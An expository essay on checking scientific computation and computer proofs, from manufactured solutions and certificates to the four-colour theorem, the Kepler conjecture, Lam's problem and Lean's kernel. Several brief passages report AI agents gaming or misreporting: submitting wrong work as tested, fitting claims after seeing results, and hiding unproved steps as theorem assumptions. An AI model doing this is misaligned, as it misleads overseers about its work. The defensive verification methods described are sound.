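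In numerical science, a correct program may break a relation slightly. A pendulum simulation can lose a little energy at each time step because it approximates the motion, so a test for exact conservation of energy would reject the program. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, describe this problem and its opposite, in which a wrong program satisfies a relation by coincidence. They tested relations on 12 small scientific programs with planted errors. Relations that matched the type of error scored 27.5% on average, compared with 6.1% for the others. Choosing a suitable relation mattered, but even suitable relations missed most of the errors.

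### Problems built to have a known answer

A solver for equations that describe heat, stress or flow normally takes a load and calculates the solution. In the method of manufactured solutions, a tester can choose the solution first, work out which load would produce it and give the solver that load.

In suitable units, the displacement *u* of a stretched string with both ends fixed satisfies −*u*″ = *f*, where *f* is the load and *u*″ is the second derivative of *u*. A tester might choose *u* = sin(π*x*) for *x* between 0 and 1, which is zero at both ends. Differentiating twice shows that the load must be *f* = π² sin(π*x*). The tester gives this load to the solver and compares its output with sin(π*x*). The test works even if no real string carries such a load.

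The output won't match exactly, because the solver works only at points separated by some distance *h*. But the tester can also check how fast the error shrinks as the points get closer together. For a method of order *p*, the error is roughly proportional to *h*^*p* when *h* is small, so halving *h* divides the error by 2^*p*. Two runs are enough to estimate the order:

*p* = log₂(error at *h* / error at *h*/2)

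| Error at *h* | Error at *h*/2 | Ratio | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.040 | 0.020 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.040 | 0.040 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the solver's method should be second order. The first row shows the result the tester hopes for. In the second row, the solver still gets closer to the right answer and would pass a check that accepted any error below 0.05. But the observed order of 1 reveals a fault, perhaps a cruder approximation at one end of the string.

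The error in the third row does not shrink, which suggests that the solver is converging to the solution of a different problem. A solver with every stiffness doubled would behave this way, because it would converge to half the chosen displacement.

The method tests whether a program solves a given equation, but not whether that equation is the right one. If an agent misreads −*u*″ as −2*u*″ and uses −2*u*″ both in the solver and to calculate the load, the observed order will still be 2. A test with *u* = *x* would also miss a wrong factor in front of *u*″, because the second derivative of a straight line is zero. No manufactured solution would reveal a wrong stiffness in the input file for the real problem.

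Two runs can also give a misleading order. If *h* is too large, the error may not yet follow the expected pattern, and if *h* is very small, rounding errors can dominate. Testers therefore usually halve *h* several times and check that the order approaches a steady value.

### Answers that come with a certificate

A solver can pass all these tests and still be wrong on the problem we need it to solve. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking each answer as the program produces it. Their checker is a separate program that must run faster than the one it checks, so it can't just repeat the original calculation. Chen and colleagues adopted the same condition for the new test cases in their 1998 report.

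One of Blum and Kannan's checkers tests a program that decides whether two networks have the same shape, meaning that relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose the program reports that networks G and H have different shapes. The checker picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and runs the program to test whether the shuffled network has the same shape as G. A correct program will answer yes if the checker picked G and no if it picked H. But if G and H really have the same shape, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either. The program can then match the expected answer only by chance, so each round exposes the error with probability one half.

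After 20 rounds, the chance of missing the mistake is about one in a million. Each round adds evidence, unlike a rerun of the recount script, because the checker makes a new random choice.

Certifying algorithms produce a certificate along with each answer, which is data that a simple separate program can use to confirm the answer. Suppose an agent has to divide a group of people into two teams so that no one is on a team with someone they dislike or who dislikes them. Mathematicians draw this as a graph, with a point for each person and a line between any two people if either dislikes the other. The graph is called bipartite if such a division exists.

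If the answer is yes, the certificate is a colouring of the points in red and blue. The checker confirms that every line joins a red point to a blue one. If the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Suppose Ana dislikes Ben, Ben dislikes Cem and Cem dislikes Ana. If Ana is red, Ben must be blue and Cem red, but then Ana and Cem have the same colour. The same thing happens in any odd loop, because alternating the colours gives the first and last points the same colour. The checker only needs to confirm that the lines are in the graph, that they form a loop and that their number is odd.

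If the checker and the graph are correct, no wrong answer can pass this check, no matter who wrote the program that found the certificate or how they wrote it. Readers therefore need to trust a small checker instead of a large program. But if somebody left a line out of the graph, a valid colouring can still put two people who dislike each other on the same team.

Certificates can also improve on relations. For the shortest-route problem, the program can list the distance from the starting point to every other point. The checker confirms that the starting point has distance 0 and that no listed distance is larger than a neighbour's distance plus the length of the road between them. If both hold, no route to a point can be shorter than its listed distance, so if the program's route has that length, it is a shortest route. A wrong program could still pass the test that compares A to B with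 B to A by making the same mistake in both directions.

The certificate for a very large search may be too long for anyone to read, so people have to rely on a program to check it. Independent proof checkers do the same job for formal proofs.

### Properties declared before the result

Most claims about data have no certificate and no equation to solve, but the author can still declare in advance what the data would have to show for the claim to hold. ARATest, the tool described in *From Prose to Properties*, turns this declaration into a test. The declaration specifies which quantities the test compares, on which cases and with what margin.

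One claim in the study is that a new measure predicts the accuracy of image classifiers better than an older one on four named datasets. The claim holds on all four. On a fifth dataset the older measure does much better, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.58. The original claim explicitly excludes the fifth dataset, so ARATest reports that the claim holds and notes the exception. If an agent could choose the datasets after seeing the correlations, it could make many false claims pass by leaving out the datasets that contradict them.

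The study started with 243 claims from 33 research projects. Only 55 received a declaration that an AI reviewer accepted as faithful to the claim, and ARATest could connect 54 of these, 22% of the total, to the evidence. Of those 54, 14 remained undecided, seven because they depended on numbers that were rounded too coarsely. Of the 189 claims without a usable test, 123 needed a different kind of verification, for example because they were general theorems. The share of claims with a usable test may be even lower for new papers, because the developers designed the tool's catalogue of tests using these same claims.

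The eight failures had different causes, so somebody has to look into each one. Two exposed errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed. One paper reported an 8.4-fold training speed-up, but the times in its own table gave 8.66. Two more failures came from smaller mismatches in the source material. The remaining four came from the AI-made paper summaries that ARATest read. One summary had two columns of a table swapped.

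Once a declaration was in place, the fixed test caught many more errors than an AI judge. The researchers planted 553 errors in tables from two papers. ARATest detected all of them, while a language model with the same evidence detected 342 and another with a calculator detected 319. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls. But this comparison started from correct declarations, and writing those was the hard part. In an earlier round with fewer kinds of test, the AI reviewer rejected six of the 24 declarations, mostly because the declarations had changed the claim.

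The study does not show how well declarations work when agents write them before seeing the data. ARATest's developers want agents to write declarations during the research, but in the study an agent added them to finished work. The agent had to save its first attempt before seeing any verdict. This prevented it from adjusting the test to get a pass, but the claims had already been fitted to the results.

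### Choosing checks that miss different errors

None of these methods is fully independent of the work it checks. The same model may read the task, write the solver, choose the relation and work out the load for a manufactured solution. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions of a program fail independently at the very low failure rates required when lives depend on software. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure to show that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs.

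This is a strong argument against multiplying small failure rates, but most scientific claims don't need odds of a billion to one. A second check can also be worth running even if it isn't independent of the first. If a claim must pass both checks, no more false claims get through than would pass the better check alone. The second check's value depends on which of the errors the first one misses it can catch.

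Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that software might need methods equivalent to those used in hardware design. They noted that hardware designers work out which faults could disable all the backups at once and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the backups fail differently.

For an AI agent's solver, this means first considering which errors are likely. A manufactured solution is a good way to check for mistakes in the numerical method. It would not have caught the material parameter that Kimi K3 misread, because the tester supplies the parameters for the manufactured problem. A second solver by the same model might well have repeated the misreading. To catch it, someone else would have to take the parameter from the original task description and calculate at least one expected stress without seeing Kimi K3's code or tests.

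## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians have argued about what a passing program proves since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Nobody could repeat the computation by hand, and almost thirty years passed before anyone proved that programs of this kind did what the proof required. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, had a similar history between 1998 and 2014.

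### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Appel and Haken's proof grew out of a wrong one that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the one with the fewest countries. A formula of Euler's implies that countries have fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one country has five or fewer. If it has three, merging it with one of them gives a map with fewer countries, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is restored, its three neighbours use at most three colours, so it can have the fourth. The original map therefore doesn't need five colours, which contradicts the assumption.

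A country with four neighbours is harder to colour if they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. The red neighbour and all the red or green countries connected to it through other red or green countries form a chain. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the middle country. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it forms a closed loop with the middle country, with the blue and yellow neighbours on opposite sides. The chain of blue and yellow countries that starts from the blue neighbour can't cross this loop to reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping blue and yellow along that chain frees blue for the middle country.

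With five neighbours, Kempe's argument needs two swaps, and the first can disturb the chain the second relies on. According to Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake eleven years later.

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan but replaced single countries with configurations, which are clusters of neighbouring countries. Their list had to be unavoidable, meaning every map contains at least one configuration on it. Each configuration also had to be reducible, meaning it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. If both conditions hold, no map needs five colours. Kempe's list of countries with two, three, four or five neighbours is unavoidable, but the country with five neighbours isn't reducible. Appel and Haken's list had 1,476 configurations.

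A computer program checked whether each configuration was reducible by going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. A colouring passes if it extends to the countries inside, or if swaps like Kempe's turn it into one that does. The largest rings had 14 countries, which allow almost 200,000 colourings. The computations took about 1,200 hours.

Appel and Haken showed largely by hand that the list was unavoidable, using a method called discharging. In the version that Thomas describes, each country starts with a charge of 10 × (6 − its number of neighbours), so a country with five neighbours has 10 and one with eight has −20. By Euler's formula, the charges add up to 120 on every map. Fixed rules then move charge between nearby countries without changing the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. The proof shows that every arrangement that could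 leave a country with a positive charge contains a configuration from the list. Appel and Haken used 487 rules for moving charge.

### From rerunning the programs to proving them correct

Many mathematicians objected to the proof's use of a computer. *Four Color Map Problem* (2000) reports that they complained of having seen only a program and the results of an "experiment" performed with it. The part done by hand was also in doubt. It came with nearly 2,500 diagrams over 85 pages and another 400 pages on microfiche, and as far as Thomas knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. Ulrich Schmidt made the most thorough attempt, checking about 40% of the discharging part in the year allowed for a master's thesis. Schmidt found an error in the procedure, and Appel and Haken published a corrected, book-length version in 1989. The error was not in their programs, so rerunning them could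 not have exposed it.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof, gave up and wrote their own, which appeared in 1997. It needs only 633 configurations and 32 rules. They also used a computer for the discharging cases, with a script of about 13,000 lines that a program can check and a person could in principle read. They acknowledge in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014) that the 1997 article gives no proof of two of its lemmas and instead asserts that a computer has verified them. They published the programs and data.

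Two of Thomas's students then wrote their own programs, and each confirmed one of the two lemmas. Gašper Fijavž, a student of another mathematician, did the same for both. Separately written programs are better evidence than a rerun, although they can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) later proved the theorem with a different list. About a third of Appel and Haken's configurations had required a more delicate kind of reducibility, in which a smaller cluster replaces the original one. The 2009 proof avoids this kind but needs 2,822 configurations and more computing.

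None of this proved that any of the programs was correct. *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), a draft from the files of computer scientist John McCarthy, had already proposed aiming instead for a single run of a program, together with a proof that if the program answers yes, the theorem is true. Georges Gonthier achieved something very close to this in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

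In Coq, a program and a proof about it can be written in the same language. Gonthier's program `check_reducible` takes a configuration and returns true or false. Gonthier proved that whenever it returns true, the configuration is reducible in the mathematical sense. Because of that theorem, a run of the program counts as a proof, even when it covers 20 million cases. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier calls reruns of the old code "blind to the most common cause" of computer error, the programmer's own mistakes. A bug that made the 1976 program accept every configuration would have produced the same list of passes as a correct program. The same bug in `check_reducible` would have made Gonthier's theorem false, so Coq would not have accepted a proof of it.

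Gonthier first set out to verify only part of the 1997 code. He succeeded, but this raised the question of whether the code's specification was right, since a program can be proved to match a wrong definition of "reducible". He therefore formalized the whole theorem. If the definition had been too weak, the later steps that use it would have failed. Readers now had to trust only Coq and the short statement of the theorem, not the programs or the definitions inside the proof.

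### Hales and Ferguson's three computations

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. The balls in that arrangement fill π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It divides space into cells so that the problem reduces to one ball and its close neighbours. Any counterexample would then produce a graph, with a point for each neighbouring ball and a line between balls that are close together. Hales and Ferguson called the graphs that could come from a counterexample "tame". One computer program listed the tame graphs, and a second ruled them out with linear programs, which are systems of simple inequalities. A third proved the harder, nonlinear inequalities that the argument relies on.

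| Computation | 1998 proof | Formal proof of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tame graphs | 5,128 in the list | 18,762 in the list |
| Linear programs | About 100,000 | 43,078 |
| Nonlinear inequalities | About 1,000 | Nearly 1,000, split into more than 23,000 |

The two columns differ because the formal proof follows a new version of the argument, which divides space differently and leaves more of the work to the computer.

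Testing sample points can't prove that a nonlinear inequality holds at every point of a range, so Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, in which the program calculates with whole ranges instead of single numbers. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with the function *x* − arctan *x* for *x* between 1 and 2. Over that range arctan *x* lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11. This bound doesn't show whether the difference is always positive, but we can get better bounds by splitting the range at 1.5. In the lower half the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017, and in the upper half it is at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392, so it is positive at every point from 1 to 2. The actual proof used a more refined version of this method on functions of up to six variables.

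The linear programs come with certificates. Suppose that a graph could come from a real arrangement of balls only if two quantities *x* and *y* satisfied these conditions:

*x* − √2 *y* ≤ π,  *x* + *y* ≤ √35,  *x* ≥ 5,  *y* ≥ 0

Replacing √2 with 1.42, π with 3.15 and √35 with 6 makes the conditions slightly looser, so it cannot remove a solution. Multiplying the second condition by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the *y* terms and leaves 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67, so *x* is less than 4.83. This contradicts *x* ≥ 5, so the graph is impossible. The multipliers 1 and 1.42 are the certificate, and the checker only has to do the addition.

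### Twelve referees and a strong degree of conviction

*Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof, and their verdict is usually quoted as "99% certain". *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) gives a fuller statement from the reviewing process. The reviewers, who did much of the work in a three-year seminar, found specific assertions "essentially correct in every case tested" and reached a "strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right.

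This was evidence, but it was poorly suited to a proof that relied on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, any one of which could have left a gap if false. Even if 300 randomly chosen assertions had all been correct, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence.

The programs were harder still to review. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in several languages and Ferguson 137,000 lines of C, though much of that was copied. By comparison, the programs for the 1997 four-colour proof had fewer than 3,000 lines. The interval arithmetic depended on rounding every bound in the safe direction, so the code changed the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places. A mistake in any of them could have affected later calculations. Some computations cited in the proof were hard to find in the code. The referees took only "a passing glance" at the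 more than 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame graphs.

Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees became exhausted and quit. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The editors of the *Annals* adopted a policy that referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line, but would instead examine the authors' methods for minimizing errors. Hales and Ferguson had taken such precautions, such as writing separate programs for the inequalities and comparing the results.

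### What Flyspeck checked and what it found

Hales announced a formal proof project, Flyspeck, in 2003, partly out of frustration with the referees. It finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years and produced roughly half a million lines of proof scripts. Most of the proof is in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose central checking code is only a few hundred lines long.

The final theorem is short. Take balls of radius 1, and let *N* be the number of their centres within a distance *r* of the origin. Then for every arrangement there is a constant *c* such that, for all *r* of at least 1:

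*N* ≤ π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

A ball of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so the density is roughly *N*/*r*³, which is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. As *r* grows, *c*/*r* approaches 0, which leaves Kepler's bound of π/√18.

The project corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the "main estimate", the hardest part of the original text. That argument moved groups of balls until the boundary of each region became a simple polygon, but it overlooked that another ball might block the movement. Hales and five colleagues noticed the gap while preparing the more detailed text for formalization. The repair, which takes about 13 pages of their 2009 paper, shows that the blocked arrangement cannot occur, so the conclusion was right even though the original proof was incomplete.

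The formalization of the tame graphs confirmed that the 1998 list was complete, although nearly half of its entries were duplicates or graphs that weren't tame. It also exposed a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The bug hadn't affected the original result because that computation never ran the faulty lines. But when Hales changed the definition of "tame" for the new version of the proof, the bug caused the program to miss two graphs in an early draft.

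The first formal proof of the list's completeness defined a planar graph, one that can be drawn without crossing lines, as any graph that Hales's old algorithm could generate. By this definition, the list would have been complete even if the algorithm had missed some planar graphs. The rest of the project used a standard definition, so Hales had to prove that the algorithm generates every relevant planar graph, which he calls "a very unpleasant experience". An error in the first definition would have shown up at this step, because the two halves of the proof would not have fitted together.

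The graph classification was done in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and its statement was translated by hand into HOL Light, which accepts it as an assumption. In the project's official account, Hales and colleagues consider this translation the most likely place for an error, though it involves no mathematical reasoning.

Flyspeck verified a different proof from the 1998 one, with a different set of inequalities, so it leaves open whether the original programs had other bugs. It does establish the theorem, which is what most readers care about.

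Verifying the nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours in 2014. A second run at Radboud University took about 9,370 and gave identical results. A bug in the proof search can make it fail but should not make HOL Light accept a false inequality. Hardware faults therefore make up a larger share of the remaining risk, and a rerun on other machines can catch them.

### Lam's search for a projective plane

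A search that finds nothing is especially hard to check, because a broken search can also find nothing. The best-known case is the search for a projective plane of order 10. A projective plane of order *n* has *n*² + *n* + 1 points and the same number of lines, with *n* + 1 points on each line. Any two lines meet in exactly one point, and exactly one line passes through any two points. The plane of order 2, for example, has seven points and seven lines of three points each. Planes exist whenever *n* is a power of a prime number, and theory rules out order 6. The first doubtful case is therefore order 10, where a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines.

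In 1989 Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz completed a computer search that found no projective plane of order 10. A separate search in 2011 also found none. Both used specially written programs, and neither produced a certificate that others could check, so readers had to trust the code or write their own program to test the result.

Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) expressed the problem as a set of logical conditions in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*. For each line and point, a variable is true if the point is on the line. Two lines cannot share two points, so for every two lines and two points, at least one of the four variables must be false. Further conditions describe the rest of the plane. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies all the conditions.

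If no choice works, the solver can write out a proof. For example, suppose the conditions are "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*", "not *a* or *b*" and "not *a* or not *b*". The first two together imply *a*, and the last two imply not *a*, which is a contradiction. The proof for a large problem is a long list of such steps, and a separate program checks each one. Some steps add a condition that doesn't follow from the others, but the checker accepts them only if they cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

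The certificates for the main case came to about 110 tebibytes. An earlier case had needed about one terabyte, according to *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020). Checking took about 33,000 core-hours, twice as long as the main part of the solving. This does not meet Blum and Kannan's requirement that a checker be faster than the program it checks. The certificates are still valuable because the checker is much simpler than the search and works for any problem written in this form.

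The new search also disagreed with the old ones. An intermediate step counts the ways to fill in 43 of the 111 lines on 19 of the points, treating rearrangements as the same. In the 45 cases that remained after the early steps, Lam's team had counted 639,624 ways and Bright and colleagues counted 639,075, a difference of less than 0.1%. The 2011 total matched neither count. The differences were larger in eight of the cases. In seven of them the 1989 count was too high, once by a factor of almost four, which might be harmless if the extra entries were duplicates. In the eighth, Lam's team had 5,958 and the new search found 8,040. If the old search really did omit 2,082 possibilities, it could have missed a plane.

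Nobody can find out what went wrong, because the earlier code and data no longer exist. Bright and colleagues could defend their own count because their certificates also show that it is complete. They confirmed the count a second time without removing symmetric copies, which took about 150 times as long.

The certificates prove that the logical formulas have no solution, but not that the formulas describe a projective plane correctly. Unverified scripts generated the formulas, and the argument also relies on a theoretical result from 1974 that has no formal proof. Gonthier faced the same problem after verifying the first part of the four-colour code. Bright and colleagues propose the same solution, a formal proof that includes the encoding, but as of 2020 nobody had produced one for this result.

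### Whether a computer proof is an experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, which means going through it and seeing that it is right, but nobody can survey Appel and Haken's computation. Belief in the theorem therefore rests on evidence that the computer and its program are reliable. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem through a kind of experiment. He compared the computer to an imaginary genius called Simon, whose colleagues grow so used to his being right that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

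One reply was that long proofs had always needed some trust. Wadler (2005), in *Two articles on formal computer proof*, quotes the mathematician E. B. Davies, who thought that an able mathematician could have absorbed any existing proof within a few weeks in 1875, but that this was far from true by 1975. Adding up a long column of figures also relies on memory and marks on paper. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof matters for checking it, but is not part of what makes it a proof.

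In 1998 Tyler Burge went further by extending to computers his earlier argument that people are entitled to accept what another person tells them unless they have a reason for doubt, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. On this view, the hardware has to work for us to gain knowledge from a computer proof, just as our memory has to work when we follow a written proof, but facts about the hardware are not part of the justification. This knowledge can therefore be as independent of experience as other mathematical knowledge.

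Burge's argument is most plausible for a source with no known record of error. Hamdi and colleagues found that AI agents often submit wrong work that they have tested, so the argument gives much less support to an agent's report that a check passed.

Very different risks are also grouped together in the dispute. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* reproduces an analysis in which the four-colour theorem holds "almost certainly", unless there was an error in the mathematical reasoning or in the hardware of all the computers used. Thomas considered the risk of such a hardware error negligible, since the same fault would have to appear on every machine and with every compiler. The larger risk was a mistake in a program. Tymoczko was right that belief in the 1976 result depended on evidence about a program's reliability, but Gonthier's proof replaced most of that evidence with a theorem.

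Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, also writing in 1979, doubted that formal proofs could play this role. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, exposing errors along the way. They thought nobody would do this for a formal verification of a program, because it is long and tedious. They added that "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will". Bernstein (2025) uses this passage as an epigraph in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, still described Appel and Haken's proof as "not checkable by a human".

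The histories of the two theorems support part of this argument. Four mathematicians produced the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem because they had tried to understand the old one and wanted something simpler. Gonthier and Hales both had to rework the mathematics before they could formalize it. Buzzard notes in *The rise of formalism in mathematics* that the formal proofs of the 2000s and early 2010s, including Gonthier's, got very little reaction from other mathematicians.

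But the social process also let Kempe's mistake stand for eleven years, and referees could not finish reviewing Hales and Ferguson's proof. The prediction about formal proofs has not held up either. Bernstein wrote machine-checked proofs for four papers, spending only a few weeks on each. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had produced in 11 days.

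No community will read such a proof the way De Millo and colleagues had in mind, but people still need to audit it. The official account of Flyspeck recommends that auditors run the scripts, look for unapproved axioms and examine the definitions behind the final statement. It also recommends that they assume malicious intent, since someone under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw in the proof assistant.

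## What a proof assistant checks and what it trusts

Anyone who believes a 13-million-line Lean proof is relying on Lean, a large program with a compiler, an editor interface and many tools for building proofs. Most of that code could be wrong without causing Lean to accept an invalid proof, because only a small part of it, the kernel, checks whether proofs are valid.

### From source file to verdict

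Suppose somebody wants to prove that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. In Lean, the theorem and its proof could look like this:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions and an assumption, *h*, that both hold. The conclusion comes after the last single colon. The other lines are tactics, which are commands for building a proof. `constructor` splits the conclusion into its two halves, and each `exact` line proves one half from the assumption.

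Lean processes such a file in stages, which the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. A parser turns the characters into a tree, and macros expand abbreviations. The elaborator then translates everything into a much simpler core language, filling in what the author left out and running the tactics. For this theorem it produces a proof term, which is the whole proof written as one expression:

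```lean
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The rule `And.intro` takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof that both hold. Since `h.right` is a proof of *q* and `h.left` is a proof of *p*, the kernel determines that the whole term proves "*q* and *p*". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

If a bug in a tactic had put the two halves in the wrong order, the term would have proved "*p* and *q*" instead. The kernel would have rejected it because this differs from the statement to be proved. The Lean Language Reference points out that, because of this check, bugs in tactics don't threaten Lean's soundness, which means that Lean never accepts a proof of a false statement. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same division of work in the Rocq proof assistant.

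The kernel examines only the finished proof term, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, or whether a language model found it by guessing, copying or searching at random. The elaborator does have to translate the statement correctly, because the kernel can't check whether it means what the author intended. As one user explains in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, only the definitions and the theorem statement have to be elaborated correctly.

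### Milner's abstract type and Lean's stored proofs

Lean keeps the proof term, but a proof assistant can protect its kernel without storing any proofs. Robin Milner showed how in the 1970s with his LCF system. He designed a programming language, ML, that lets programmers define an abstract type, a kind of data that only a few chosen functions can create. In LCF, "theorem" is such a type, and the chosen functions are the rules of logic. One rule might take the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and return the theorem "B".

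The rest of the system can call these functions in any order, but ML rejects any code that tries to make a theorem in another way. If a theorem exists, valid steps must have produced it, so the system doesn't need to store those steps. HOL Light, which checked most of the Kepler proof, follows this design.

Storing the proof takes much more memory, but the proof term then serves as a certificate that another program can check later without running any of the code that produced it. Someone who doubts an LCF-style proof usually has to run it again, unless the system also recorded its steps.

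### What the axiom report lists

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, but anyone can add an axiom. The placeholder `sorry` marks an unfinished proof. It works through an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of any statement.

Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem that the kernel has accepted. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof contains `sorry`. A user can find such gaps with `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name, which lists every axiom the proof depends on, including those used by earlier theorems.

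| Entry in the list | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | Standard axioms of ordinary mathematics in Lean |
| `sorryAx` | Some step has no proof |
| A name containing `_native` | Compiled code calculated a result that the kernel did not check |
| Anything else | Somebody added an assumption |

Lean's documentation gives the exact form of the three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so one can replace the other anywhere. When mathematicians treat different objects as the same, such as the hours 1 and 13 on a twelve-hour clock, `Quot.sound` makes the merged objects equal. `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a collection is not empty and gives one of the collection's members, without a method for calculating which one.

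The proof assistant's report doesn't list unproved steps that an author has added to the theorem as assumptions, as agents did in the MIP\*=RE project. These assumptions are part of the theorem's statement, so only someone who reads the statement will notice them.

Code that runs while Lean builds a proof can also try to store a theorem without sending it through the kernel. The tool lean4checker guards against simple attempts by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. For work that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter tool, comparator. It builds the submission in a sandbox that limits what the code can do, compares the theorem with a trusted statement, checks the axioms and can check the proof with several independent kernels.

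### Calculations inside and outside the kernel

Some theorems depend on calculations, such as checking whether 10,007 is prime. Lean's `decide` tactic has the kernel carry out the calculation, which is slow because the kernel has to work through the definitions step by step. A faster tactic, `native_decide`, compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and adds the answer as an axiom.

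Running compiled code makes checking faster, but it also requires trusting Lean's compiler and every library function that Lean replaces with a faster version in compiled code. If one of those replacements gives a different answer from the definition that the kernel uses, Lean can accept a false theorem.

A long search can sometimes stay inside the kernel. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) studies the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of every prime that divides it, as 8 and 9 are.

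If such a triple began with an even number, the first and third numbers would both be even and differ by 2. One of them would then be divisible by 2 but not by 4, so it would not be powerful. The first and third numbers must therefore be odd. Every odd powerful number can be written as *a*²*b*³, so a program can list all those below 10¹⁴ and look for two that differ by 2. There are seven such pairs, starting with 25 and 27. In all seven, the number in between is not powerful. For example, 26 is divisible by 2 but not by 4.

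The kernel finished an early version of this search up to 10⁸ in 12.6 seconds but ran into memory limits at 10⁹. Mian and Siddique therefore split the range up to 10¹⁴ into 3,204 intervals. They proved that if the calculation for every interval returns "true", the list of pairs is complete. The kernel checked 3,524 intervals for this proof and a separate one up to 10¹², which took about 46 processor-hours. The axiom report for both theorems lists only the three standard axioms.

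A Python program separately calculated the expected pairs for each interval. The proof doesn't depend on Python, but a disagreement could have exposed a fault in the kernel's arithmetic. A bug in one of the project's scripts caused it to report a failed check as a success, but the final theorem depends on every check, so Lean could not have completed the proof with one missing.

An older search for consecutive powerful numbers reached 10²², a hundred million times as far as Mian and Siddique's result, but its evidence is much weaker because it relied on an undocumented program.

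Hellwig (2026), in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture*, instead relies on calculations done outside the kernel to prove a theorem about finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. The conjecture, which dates from 1996, is that every extension of one finite field to a larger one contains an element with two useful properties at once. The proof needs large finite calculations, which are done by 25 programs that each return true or false. The kernel did check a proof that if any of these programs returns "true", the mathematical statement it stands for holds.

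Hellwig's method resembles Gonthier's for the four-colour theorem, but readers must also trust Lean's compiler and interpreter to run the 25 programs correctly. This is still much better than trusting an unverified program, because the kernel has ruled out errors in the programs' logic.

The axiom report for Hellwig's theorem lists four entries besides the standard three. Two let the proof use the results of the outside calculations, and the other two are published theorems that Hellwig assumed. One of those theorems covers part of the conjecture, and its published proof also relies on a computer calculation.

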